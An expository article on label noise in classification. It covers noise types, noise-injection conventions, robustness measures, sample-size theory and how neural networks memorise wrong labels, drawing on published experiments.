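# Wrong training labels: how neural networks and random forests cope, and when cleaning the data works better

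## What label noise is and how robustness to it is measured

In supervised classification, a learning algorithm uses examples labelled with their classes, such as emails marked as spam or tumours marked as benign, to produce a classifier, which assigns classes to new cases. Some of the labels are usually wrong, and researchers call these errors label noise. An algorithm is robust to label noise if its accuracy on correctly labelled test data falls only a little as more of its training labels are wrong.

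An algorithm that is accurate on the original labels may not be robust to label noise. *Becoming More Robust to Label Noise with Classifier Diversity* (Smith and Martinez, 2014) compared five learning algorithms on 54 data sets. Multilayer perceptrons (a type of neural network) and random forests (large collections of decision trees) were the most accurate on the original labels, but the least accurate once the experimenters had corrupted 20 percent or more of the training labels.

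### The five learners

All five start from the same kind of table, with one row per example, one column per feature (such as age, blood pressure or pixel brightness) and a final column for the class.

A decision tree classifies a case by testing one feature at a time, such as whether age exceeds 50. Each result leads to another test or to an end point, called a leaf, where the tree predicts the most common class among the training examples that reached it. C4.5, the tree algorithm in the comparison, grows a large tree and then prunes branches that rest on too little evidence. RIPPER produces if-then rules. It adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers few examples of other classes, then drops conditions that do not help on training examples it held back.

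Training the 5-nearest-neighbour method involves little more than storing the training set. To classify a new case, the method finds the five most similar stored examples and predicts their majority class.

A multilayer perceptron consists of layers of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a curved function. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the outputs closer to the recorded labels. The network has one output unit per class and predicts the class with the largest output. A random forest grows many decision trees, each on its own bootstrap sample (a random sample of the training set drawn with replacement). Each test within a tree can use only a random subset of the features. To classify a case, the forest adds up the class counts from the leaves that the case reaches in all the trees.

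### Three kinds of label error

The standard taxonomy, from *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014), sorts label noise by what the probability of a wrong label depends on. For an example with features x and true class y, this probability is written e(x, y).

If e is the same for every example, the noise is random, or "noisy completely at random" (NCAR). In Frénay and Verleysen's description of the usual version, a biased coin determines whether the label is wrong. If it is, a fair die with one face for each of the other classes determines the wrong label. Slips by people paid to label data online, an example from *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), are roughly this kind of error.

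In class-dependent noise, also called "noisy at random" (NAR), e varies with the true class y but not with the features. Frénay and Verleysen give a medical example: doctors may confirm a disease with a biopsy, which is too invasive for healthy volunteers, so the volunteers get a less accurate test and more of them are mislabeled. A transition matrix, a table with one row per true class and one column per recorded class, describes this noise completely.

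In the most general case, e also depends on the features. This is called feature-dependent noise, or "noisy not at random" (NNAR), and it includes the errors people make because an example is hard to classify. A handwritten 4 whose open top has filled in looks like a 9, and a dog in a low-contrast photograph can be mistaken for a black cat. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) give both examples in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, where they create such errors on purpose by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers relabel them. A single overall error rate reveals little about this kind of noise because, as Frénay and Verleysen point out, it can be close to zero while errors are concentrated in one region of the data.

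Each type includes the one before it as a special case, and all three assume that errors arise by chance. When an attacker chooses which labels to falsify, the problem is different and is usually called poisoning. The names of the types are not used consistently. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) classifies chance errors that depend on features as NAR and reserves NNAR for adversarial corruption, so "NNAR noise" can mean either kind of error.

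### How experimenters inject noise

Measuring robustness directly requires data sets in which someone has found all the wrong labels. Frénay and Kabán note in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* that only a few exist. Most experimenters, including Smith and Martinez, therefore inject noise, meaning they add wrong labels themselves at a rate they choose.

1. Shuffle the data set and split it, two thirds for training and one third for testing, with the same class proportions in both parts.
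2. Select n percent of the training examples at random and give them new labels. Leave the test labels alone.
3. Train each learner on the corrupted training set.
4. Record the share of test examples that each resulting classifier gets right.
5. Do this ten times with fresh shuffles and average the results, for n = 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40.

Many other studies use cross-validation, in which every example is used for testing at some point. *Noisy Data in Data Mining*, a reference site run by the SCI2S research group at the University of Granada, describes how to add noise in this setup. The experimenter corrupts a copy of the whole data set and splits the copy and the original in the same way. The training parts then come from the copy and the test parts from the original.

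Both procedures keep injected errors out of the test labels, because otherwise the classifier's mistakes couldn't be distinguished from mistakes in the labels. If 20 percent of the test labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 80 percent.

However, data sets also contain natural noise, meaning errors that were there before anyone injected more. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) puts the typical share at roughly 5 percent, citing earlier empirical work. Even at an injected rate of zero, then, an unknown share of the labels may be wrong. The natural and injected rates do not simply add up, because flipping labels at random can correct existing errors. Suppose 5 percent of the labels in a two-class data set are already wrong and an experimenter flips a random 20 percent of all labels. One in five of the old errors flips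 back to the correct class, and the final error rate is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23 percent rather than 25.

### Nominal and effective noise rates

In step 2, the experimenter can draw the new label either from the other classes only or from all classes, including the one the example already had. Drawing from all classes can halve the amount of noise, because some of the selected examples keep their old label.

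The nominal rate is the share of labels selected for corruption, and the effective rate is the share that end up wrong. (For simplicity, take the original labels as correct.) If the draw excludes the original label, the two rates are equal. If it includes the original and there are K classes, each selected example keeps its label with probability 1/K, so

effective rate = nominal rate × (K − 1) / K.

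| Classes | 10% nominal | 20% nominal | 40% nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% | 36% |

The gap between the two conventions is largest, and most misleading, with two classes. Two-class labels become useless at an effective rate of 50 percent, because a recorded label then carries no information about the true one. A nominal 40 percent is an effective rate of 40 percent under one convention, which is close to that limit, but only 20 percent under the other.

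Published descriptions often leave unclear which convention applies. Sáez (2022), in *Noise Models in Classification*, reviewed 72 ways of injecting noise and found that researchers use the words "symmetric" and "uniform" for both conventions. Sáez proposes "uniform" for draws that exclude the original label and "completely-uniform" for draws that include it. Even a formula may not settle the question. Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, define a draw from all K classes and describe the result as approximately 100·φ percent noise, where φ is the nominal rate. Yet they explain one two-class result by saying that the labels invert as the noise level rises, which can happen only if the draw excludes the original label. With two classes, the formula as written would leave half of the labels correct even at φ = 1.

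Smith and Martinez write that "a new label is chosen uniformly from the possible class labels", which may or may not include the original label. This ambiguity does not undermine the comparison between their five learners, since the same rule applied to all of them, but it makes it unclear how much noise it took to reverse their order. On the two-class data sets, the 20 percent level may have meant 20 percent wrong labels or only 10.

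### Measures of robustness

Let A₀ be a learner's test accuracy, in percent, with no injected noise, and Aₓ its accuracy when the noise level is x percent. The simplest measure of robustness is the absolute drop, A₀ − Aₓ, in percentage points. The relative loss of accuracy divides the drop by the starting value:

RLAₓ = (A₀ − Aₓ) / A₀.

Smaller values mean greater robustness on both measures, but neither shows whether a learner is any good. A classifier that ignores its training data and gives every case the same class loses nothing when the labels deteriorate. It is perfectly robust and has no use. SCI2S makes the same point in general terms: good behaviour with noise requires high accuracy without noise as well as robustness. The group's own alternative is the equalized loss of accuracy,

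ELAₓ = (100 − Aₓ) / A₀,

where lower is again better. A little algebra shows what it does. ELAₓ equals RLAₓ plus (100 − A₀) / A₀, so it adds to the relative loss a penalty for errors the learner already made before anyone injected noise.

Three invented learners show how far the measures can disagree.

| Learner | A₀ | A₂₀ | Drop | RLA₂₀ | ELA₂₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 80 | 10 | 11.1% | 0.22 |
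| Q | 75 | 72 | 3 | 4.0% | 0.37 |
| R | 90 | 70 | 20 | 22.2% | 0.33 |

P loses more than three times as many points as Q but is still more accurate at both noise levels, by 15 points and then by 8. Anyone choosing between them by drop or RLA would pick Q, the worse learner. R starts 15 points ahead of Q and ends 2 points behind, as the perceptrons and forests did on a smaller scale. The order reverses whenever the leader's drop exceeds its rival's by more than the original lead, so a slightly steeper decline is enough when the lead is small. R still has a better ELA than Q, even though Q is more accurate at 20 percent noise. For someone who knows roughly how noisy the data are, plain accuracy at that noise level is the better guide. The drop and the RLA are more useful for studying why a learner declines.

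Another common measure answers a different question, namely how much a noise-handling technique helps at a given noise level. If a learner's accuracy is A without the technique and B with it, then

percent reduction in error = 100 × (B − A) / (100 − A).

Suppose a technique raises R's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent. Its errors fall from 30 to 21 per hundred cases, a reduction of 30 percent. A negative reduction means the technique increased errors. Large reductions are easier to achieve in learners that noise has hurt badly, and they do not imply high accuracy. Even after its 30 percent reduction, R is one percentage point less accurate than an untreated P.

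### Built-in tolerance and external cleaning

Smith and Martinez (2013), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks*, and SCI2S both divide the defences against wrong labels into two groups. One is built-in tolerance, which is anything in a learner or its training procedure that limits the effect of wrong labels. Examples include pruning in C4.5, the voting of trees in a forest, and early stopping, which ends a network's training when its accuracy on held-back data stops improving. Another example is a specially designed loss function, the quantity that training minimises. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) studies losses for which uniform random noise leaves the theoretically best solution unchanged.

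External cleaning is a separate step before the final training. It identifies suspicious labels and removes, down-weights or relabels those examples. Any learner can use the cleaned data, whereas a built-in defence works only for its own algorithm. However, cleaning takes computing time and can remove good examples, and SCI2S warns that a given method detects only specific types of noise.

Some methods discard examples during training, so they seem to combine built-in robustness and external cleaning. They count as external cleaning if the discarding happens in a separate step before the final model begins to train. If a network drops examples during its own training and then serves as the final classifier, the defence is built in. The same mechanism can also be used for external cleaning. Automatic noise removal, one of the techniques in the 2014 comparison, trains a network that changes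 improbable labels as it goes. Smith and Martinez deleted the examples whose labels the network had changed, then trained other learners on the rest.

A baseline described as "no noise handling" can still tolerate some label noise, because C4.5 prunes its trees and a random forest combines the votes of many trees. Comparing a cleaning method with such a baseline therefore measures only what cleaning adds to this built-in tolerance. If cleaning brings no improvement, it may be removing errors that the learner could already withstand.

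## Why learners that fit finer patterns lose more to wrong labels

When Smith and Martinez raised the noise level from zero to 20 percent, the average accuracy of perceptrons and forests fell from about 81 to about 72 percent, and that of the other three learners from about 79 to about 74. Perceptrons and forests probably lost more partly because they can fit finer patterns. A fine pattern depends on few training examples, so a few wrong labels can create a false one or hide a real one. Short calculations give the size of this effect for random noise and two classes.

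### Noise narrows the gaps between classifiers

A hypothesis is any classifier that a learner could produce. Let r be its true error, the share of new cases it gets wrong. Suppose that every recorded label is wrong with the same probability e, which is below one half. The learner cannot observe r. It can only count how often the hypothesis disagrees with the recorded labels, and there are two ways to disagree:

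- The hypothesis is wrong and the label is right, with probability r(1 − e).
- The hypothesis is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − r)e.

If both are wrong they agree, because there is only one wrong class. The total is the hypothesis's noisy error:

noisy error = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r.

Diochnos credits this identity to Angluin and Laird, who proposed the random noise model in 1988. Since 1 − 2e is positive, hypotheses rank in the same order by noisy error as by true error. With unlimited data, a learner could ignore the noise and pick the hypothesis that disagrees least with the labels.

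However, the gaps between hypotheses shrink by the factor 1 − 2e. Two hypotheses with true errors of 5 and 10 percent have noisy errors of 23 and 26 percent when e is 20 percent, and 41 and 42 percent when e is 40 percent. In the second case, the five-point gap has shrunk to one point, which chance can easily hide in a limited sample.

The gaps shrink less when there are more classes. If the errors spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, the same reasoning gives a factor of 1 − eK/(K − 1). At 40 percent noise, the factor is 0.56 with ten classes and 0.2 with two.

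### The cost in training examples

Angluin and Laird also worked out how many examples are enough to overcome the noise. In Diochnos's statement of their theorem, the learner chooses from a finite set H of hypotheses that includes the true classifier, and it picks one with the fewest disagreements on m noisy examples. The true error of its choice is below t, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (t²(1 − 2e)²).

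Strictly, e here is an upper bound on the noise rate that the learner knows in advance.

The denominator comes from the shrunken gaps. A hypothesis with true error t has a noisy error only t(1 − 2e) higher than that of the true classifier. To tell the two apart, the learner needs to estimate each noisy error to within half that difference, and the number of examples required grows with the inverse square of the difference. The numerator grows with the logarithm of |H|, the number of hypotheses, because each additional hypothesis is another chance for a bad one to look good on this particular sample. Lowering δ, the permitted risk of failure, also raises the number of examples required, but only slowly.

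Noise therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2e)². The factor is about 1.6 at 10 percent noise, 2.8 at 20 percent, 6.3 at 30 percent and 25 at 40 percent. On two-class data, a nominal noise rate of 40 percent can require either 25 or only 2.8 times as many examples, depending on how the experimenter draws the new labels.

Flexible learners have so many hypotheses in H that even the logarithm of their number can be large. For example, a learner that divides the feature space into a fixed set of regions and assigns one of two classes to each has 2¹⁰ hypotheses with 10 regions and 2¹⁰⁰ with 100. The logarithm therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions. The table gives the number of examples that guarantees a true error below 10 percent with 95 percent probability.

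| Regions | No noise | 20% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,100 | 5,900 | 53,100 |
| 100 | 14,600 | 40,600 | 365,000 |

The multiplier is the same in both rows, but the finer learner starts from a larger number. In practice the sample size is usually fixed, so wrong labels raise the limit on error instead. With 14,600 examples, making 20 percent of the labels wrong raises the guaranteed limit on true error from 3.8 to 6.4 percent for the coarse learner (2.6 points) and from 10 to 16.7 percent for the fine one (6.7 points). The fine learner can still be the better choice on clean data because it is more likely to satisfy the theorem's condition that H includes the true classifier.

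These numbers are guarantees, and actual errors may be much lower. Diochnos notes that Laird proved a sharper bound, in which the requirement grows with 1/t rather than 1/t². Diochnos adds that the argument extends to infinite sets of hypotheses if a measure of their capacity replaces the logarithm.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, derived upper and lower limits on how far a learner's error exceeds the best possible. For random two-class noise, the upper limit is proportional to √(V/n)/(1 − 2e), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and V measures the richness of the hypothesis set. It applies to a learner that ignores the noise and minimises disagreements with the training labels. The lower limit, which no learner can beat on every problem, is proportional to √(1/n)/(1 − 2e), so the factor 1/(1 − 2e) is unavoidable in the worst case. The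 lower limit does not contain V, so only the upper limit supports the claim that learners with richer hypothesis sets lose more to wrong labels.

### Copying one label or taking a vote

Nearest-neighbour methods make the same effect easy to calculate. Consider a region of the feature space where all the true labels agree. One learner copies the label of the nearest training example, so it errs whenever that label is wrong, at rate e. Another takes a majority vote among the k nearest examples and errs only if more than half of their labels are wrong. For k = 5 the probability is

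10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵,

where the terms correspond to three, four and five wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | Copy of one | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 30% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |

A majority vote of five labels removes more than nine tenths of the errors when 10 percent of labels are wrong, but only about a fifth when 40 percent are wrong. Near the 50 percent limit, even 25 labels are too few for a reliable answer.

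More data does not solve the problem for a nearest-neighbor classifier that copies the label of the single closest training example. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) proved in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels* that, where perfect classification is possible, this classifier's error approaches the noise rate rather than zero as the sample grows. The closest example gets closer, but the prediction still depends on its one label, which is as likely to be wrong as before.

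The calculation applies to other learners too. Suppose two hypotheses differ on only five training examples, and one of them is right about all five. A learner that picks whichever hypothesis disagrees with fewer labels will choose the wrong one if noise has flipped at least three of the five. The chance of that is again 5.8 percent at 20 percent noise and 31.7 percent at 40 percent. If the hypotheses differ on a single example, the chance is e. A flexible learner makes many such choices at once that a learner restricted to coarse patterns never has to make.

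### Small patterns that are real

So far the vote has had every advantage, because there was no fine pattern to find. Now add a genuine pocket, two training examples of class B surrounded by examples of class A, and consider a new case that falls inside it. With clean labels the copier gets it right. The vote of five draws on the two B examples and three A examples from outside, so it answers A every time. (A third B example would save the pocket by three votes to two, and a single wrong label among the three could then lose it again.)

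Suppose 5 percent of new cases fall in such pockets and the rest in regions where all the true labels agree. The overall error rates are then:

| Wrong labels | Copy of one | Vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 32.8% |

The copier is better until about 4.5 percent of the labels are wrong, and the vote is better from there on. (The vote does slightly better at 10 percent noise than at zero because a wrong label just outside a pocket sometimes tips the vote toward the pocket's label.) The copier leads at first and falls behind later because it relies on a single label. The learners in the 2014 comparison changed places in a similar way, though by much smaller margins.

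A learner also cannot simply keep the real pockets and ignore the false ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of many subgroups, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. Some subgroups are so rare that the training set contains only one of their members. To do well on such a subgroup, the learner has to memorise that example's label, which means reproducing it without support from similar examples. But a lone example of a useful subgroup looks just like an outlier that will never recur. In one calculation, Feldman draws 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups, with the i-th most common subgroup appearing in proportion to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

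In Feldman's model, memorising a recorded label helps as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, and it helps less as the margin between their probabilities shrinks. For two equally likely classes and random noise, this margin is 1 − 2e, the same factor as before. When a subgroup has many examples, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, and memorising a wrong one can do harm. Feldman adds that most benchmark data sets contain few errors, mainly on atypical examples, and that the learning algorithms used on them are tuned to memorise aggressively. That tuning is poorly suited to an experiment that flips a fifth of all labels at random.

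Weiss and Hirsh (1998), in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, found both sides of this trade-off in decision trees. They trained C4.5 on 200 examples at a time from a chess endgame data set and a breast cancer data set, and defined a leaf's size as the number of test examples it classified correctly. On the chess data without added noise, leaves of size 40 or less covered 5 percent of the test examples but produced half the errors. With 10 percent noise, leaves of size 100 or less covered three times as many examples as before, which suggests that wrong labels had created many false small leaves. Weiss and Hirsh then stopped C4.5 from forming nodes with fewer than 20 examples. This lowered the error at every noise level they tried except zero, and at very high levels, such as 30 percent, it worked better than C4.5's usual pruning.

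The research summary *Small Disjuncts* describes an earlier industrial case with a similar result, in which Danyluk and Provost tried to learn rules for diagnosing faults in a local telephone network. To reach high accuracy, they needed rules that each covered few examples, but they could not learn to diagnose the faults from noisy data, partly because true exceptions were hard to distinguish from errors. The errors in that data were often systematic, so the case is better evidence for the general difficulty than for the formulas for random noise.

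### Where the argument weakens

The identity requires the same noise rate everywhere. Suppose one region has no wrong labels and another has 40 percent. A hypothesis that errs on 10 percent of all cases, all in the clean region, has a noisy error 10 points above that of the true classifier. If a hypothesis instead errs on 20 percent of all cases, all in the noisy region, its noisy error is 4 points above that of the true classifier, so the learner will choose the hypothesis with twice the true error. An adversary who falsifies labels may be able to exploit this.

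The identity also concerns learners that minimise the number of disagreements, which is computationally hard in general. Many learners minimise a smoother loss function instead. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, point to counterexamples in which uniform noise makes the classifier less accurate even with unlimited data. These cover three common losses: hinge loss (used in support vector machines), logistic loss and exponential loss (used in boosting). A learner can therefore be vulnerable to wrong labels for reasons that have little to do with fitting fine patterns.

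More data can offset random noise if the learner uses it to base each prediction on more labels. Gao and colleagues proved that a nearest-neighbour vote approaches the best possible error under symmetric noise if the number of voters keeps growing while their share of the sample shrinks towards zero. The noise term in their error bound is proportional to e/((1 − 2e)√k), where e is the noise rate and k is the number of voters. Keeping this term constant as noise rises from 20 to 40 percent takes 36 times as many voters, all of which must still be close to the case being predicted. Extra data also adds examples to each pocket. With ten times as much data, the pocket of two holds about 20 examples, so a vote of five can come entirely from within it. Rarer pockets will then have only one or two examples, and the same trade-off will apply to them.

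A learner can fit every wrong label and still predict well. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) compared several learners that reproduced practically all of their noisy training labels. The task had one informative feature with eight values and 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features, and 15 percent of the labels were wrong on average. The test labels were equally noisy, so no classifier could have an error below 15 percent. With 4,096 training examples, the random forest's test error was 15.4 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for copying the label of the nearest training example and 28.0 percent for a single fully grown tree.

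Nikolaou also built a learner to isolate the reason. It stores every training label in a lookup table and returns the stored label when given the same example again. For any other case, it takes a majority vote among all training examples with the same value of the informative feature. It fits practically all the wrong labels and still has a test error of 15.0 percent, because new cases almost never match a stored example. Accuracy depends on how much a wrong label affects predictions on other cases, and a learner can fit a wrong label with little effect on those predictions.

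More data doesn't always reduce the harm from wrong labels. In the same experiments, Nikolaou trained a neural network until it fitted all its noisy labels, and its error rose from 5.1 to 7.5 percentage points above the 15 percent minimum as the training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples.

Nikolaou's experiment is unusually favourable to averaging, because each value of the informative feature has about 500 training labels and there are no small groups of examples whose pattern averaging would erase. On the 54 data sets of the 2014 comparison, random forests lost about nine points at 20 percent noise, so the voting among their trees cancelled much less of the noise there than in Nikolaou's experiment.

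## How neural networks come to fit wrong labels, and what restrains them

A neural network starts training with random weights, so at first it matches labels only by chance. How many wrong labels it fits by the end depends on how long training lasts and how much each label contributes to the weight updates.

### What each label contributes to an update

For every example, the network computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the recorded class. Each update moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the average loss, which Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write as

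gradient = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ).

Here pᵢ lists the predicted probabilities for example i, yᵢ has a 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, and Jᵢ describes how each weight affects each score. The label affects the update only through pᵢ − yᵢ. For the recorded class this difference is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives that class, so the update raises the class's score in proportion to 1 − p. An example contributes a lot while the network gives its label a low probability, and almost nothing once the network has fitted the label.

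Suppose all the examples in a group belong to class A, but one in five is labelled B. Each example shares some features with the whole group and has some of its own. The table compares a correctly labelled example with a mislabelled one, and its last column adds up the effects of four correct labels and one wrong label on the shared features.

| Stage | Probability of A (correct / mislabelled example) | Push towards A from the correct label | Push towards B from the wrong label | Net push on shared features |
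|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 towards A |
| Shared pattern learned | 80% / 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong label partly fitted | 90% / 40% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

At the start, every label pushes equally hard on the weights, so the correct labels, which are the majority, outweigh the wrong ones on the shared features. Once the network gives the correct label a probability of 80 percent, the pushes on those features cancel. A network that could use only the shared features would stop there and predict correctly for every member of the group. But no other label opposes the push on features unique to one example, and a wrong label now changes those weights four times as fast as a correct label does. The probability of the correct label for the mislabelled example eventually drops below 50 percent, and the network has then memorised the wrong label.

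Liu and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs in a linear classifier. Their data came from two overlapping clouds of points, with nearly as many features as examples. Early updates pointed towards the correct boundary and made the classifier more accurate, even on mislabelled examples. Meanwhile, correct labels contributed less and less to the updates and wrong labels contributed more, and with unlimited training the classifier memorised every wrong label.

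### Patterns before noise

The modern study of this behaviour began with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which replaced all the labels in image data sets with random ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 1.6 million weights reached 100 percent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8 percent on test images, about what guessing would give. A multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 512 units also fitted every random label. On ImageNet, which has a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95 percent of the random labels. The networks needed no new training settings and little extra time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share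 of random labels.

Those experiments established how much a network can memorise. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied when in training the memorising happens. They trained perceptrons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with noise in 20 to 80 percent of the training examples. With random labels, accuracy on validation data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the rest. The share of data points so close to a decision boundary that a tiny change to the input altered the prediction rose sharply as the networks moved from learning patterns to fitting noise.

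In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) timed the two phases in a perceptron with two hidden layers. They trained it on MNIST for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), with ten runs per noise level. Replacement labels always differed from the true ones, so the nominal and effective noise rates were equal.

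| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch with 10% of wrong labels memorised | Epoch with 50% memorised | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 11 | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 12 | 20 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 12 | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 10 | 23 | 20.0% |

With 40 percent of the labels wrong, the network at epoch 5 predicted the true class for 96 percent of the mislabelled training images, as if it were taking a vote among many labels. By epoch 200 it had memorised 98 percent of the wrong labels and behaved almost as if it were copying the label of one similar example. Such copying would give 60 percent test accuracy, and the network scored only a few points higher.

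Whether a network fits correct or wrong labels first depends on how it is trained. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that fitted wrong labels first when learning modular arithmetic with full-batch training, in which each update averages over the whole training set. A three-layer network on MNIST behaved similarly early in training. Under these conditions, a wrong label can contribute more to the first updates than a correct one.

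A network can also learn wrong labels early in training if the errors follow a pattern. When Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40 percent of the labels for each digit to the next digit, the network predicted the wrong recorded label for 21 percent of the mislabelled images after one epoch. Almost all of this happened because the network predicted the next digit for some images in each class, whether or not those images were mislabelled.

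### Fitting every label without ruining accuracy

Like Nikolaou's lookup table, a network that has memorised its wrong labels can still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. For example, *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some of which had wrong answers. The models first learned to give the true answer even to the mislabelled sums, then memorised the wrong answers, and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

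A rough calculation shows how a network can fit wrong labels with little effect on its other predictions. Suppose it stores each wrong label along its own random direction in a space with d dimensions. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so a stored label affects an unrelated case about 1/√d as strongly as its own example. The effects of m stored labels have random signs, so they partly cancel and add up to roughly √(m/d). With 100 wrong labels, the total is about 0.5 in 400 dimensions and 0.1 in 10,000. Benign overfitting needs many weak directions that can absorb the noise and a few strong ones that carry the real pattern.

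If the network has barely enough directions to fit all its labels, the stored labels interfere with one another and fitting them takes very large weights. This produces double descent, in which test error falls as the network grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit the training set, and then falls again.

Least-squares regression has exact formulas for the part of this curve that noise causes, assuming independent, normally distributed features. With n examples and d features, noise of variance σ² adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the squared error when d is below n − 1. When d is above n + 1 and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit, noise adds σ²n/(d − n − 1). For 100 examples, the added error is about σ² with 50 features, 10σ² with 90, 11σ² with 110 and 0.1σ² with 1,000. Both terms are proportional to σ², so noisier labels make the peak higher. The terms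 vanish when the labels are clean and the model is correct, but a model that leaves out relevant features can still have a peak. With 1,000 features, noise adds little error, but choosing the smallest weights adds error of its own because it shrinks the real pattern, unless that pattern lies along a few directions in which the features vary most.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from Zhang and colleagues' results that a network that can fit random labels does not choose from a simple set of hypotheses, so the simplicity of that set cannot explain why the network generalises from clean labels. In image data, overfitting to random label errors is not usually benign. The networks trained by Zhang and colleagues and by Baygorrea and Gomes fitted nearly all their wrong labels and lost much of their accuracy.

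### Adding wrong labels to a fixed amount of clean data

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported results that seem hard to reconcile with such losses. They kept every correctly labelled training example and added α randomly labelled examples for each one. On MNIST, a convolutional network still reached 91 percent accuracy with α = 100, when only about 11 percent of labels were correct. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85 percent with α = 10.

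The difference lies in the number of correct labels. Diluting MNIST's 60,000 training images with α = 100 leaves 60,000 labels that are certain to be right, in a training set of about six million. Corrupting the original 60,000 to the same degree would leave only about 600. Rolnick and colleagues found that 90 percent accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Corrupting the original set to the level of α = 50 would leave fewer than 1,200 clean labels, far below the number needed.

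These figures agree with the earlier argument that noise raises the need for data. Dilution shrinks the gaps between hypotheses by the factor 1/(1 + α). If the total number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of that factor, the number of clean examples needed grows in proportion to 1 + α. That predicts a 4.6-fold increase from α = 10 to α = 50, and Rolnick and colleagues found a fivefold increase. Smith and Martinez instead corrupted a fixed training set, which removes correct labels as well as adding wrong ones.

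Two details of the experiment matter when applying its result elsewhere. The added examples were mostly repeats of the same images with new random labels, so the network could not fit them all. But in a check on part of MNIST, using new images instead gave essentially the same accuracy. Rolnick and colleagues also chose the best of several learning rates at each noise level, and the best rate fell as noise rose.

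The effect also depended on where the added images came from. Adding randomly labeled photographs from CIFAR-100, a related data set, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only about half as much as adding randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images. Adding randomly labeled images of pure static did not reduce it noticeably. This fits the idea that a wrong label does harm through its effect on similar cases.

### Early stopping

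Early stopping leaves the updates unchanged but ends training before those that fit individual labels have had much effect. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments with 40 percent wrong labels, stopping at the best epoch instead of epoch 200 would have raised test accuracy from 65.9 to 96.5 percent. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Li and colleagues that gradient descent with early stopping is robust to label noise, and that the weights have to move far from their starting values for the network to overfit.

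Early stopping fails when real patterns take as long to learn as wrong labels. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), the gradients of both atypical and mislabelled examples conflict with those of other examples, so the network learns little from either early on. A network that stops training early may therefore miss the small genuine pockets discussed above. Without noise, the MNIST perceptron performed best only after about 109 epochs.

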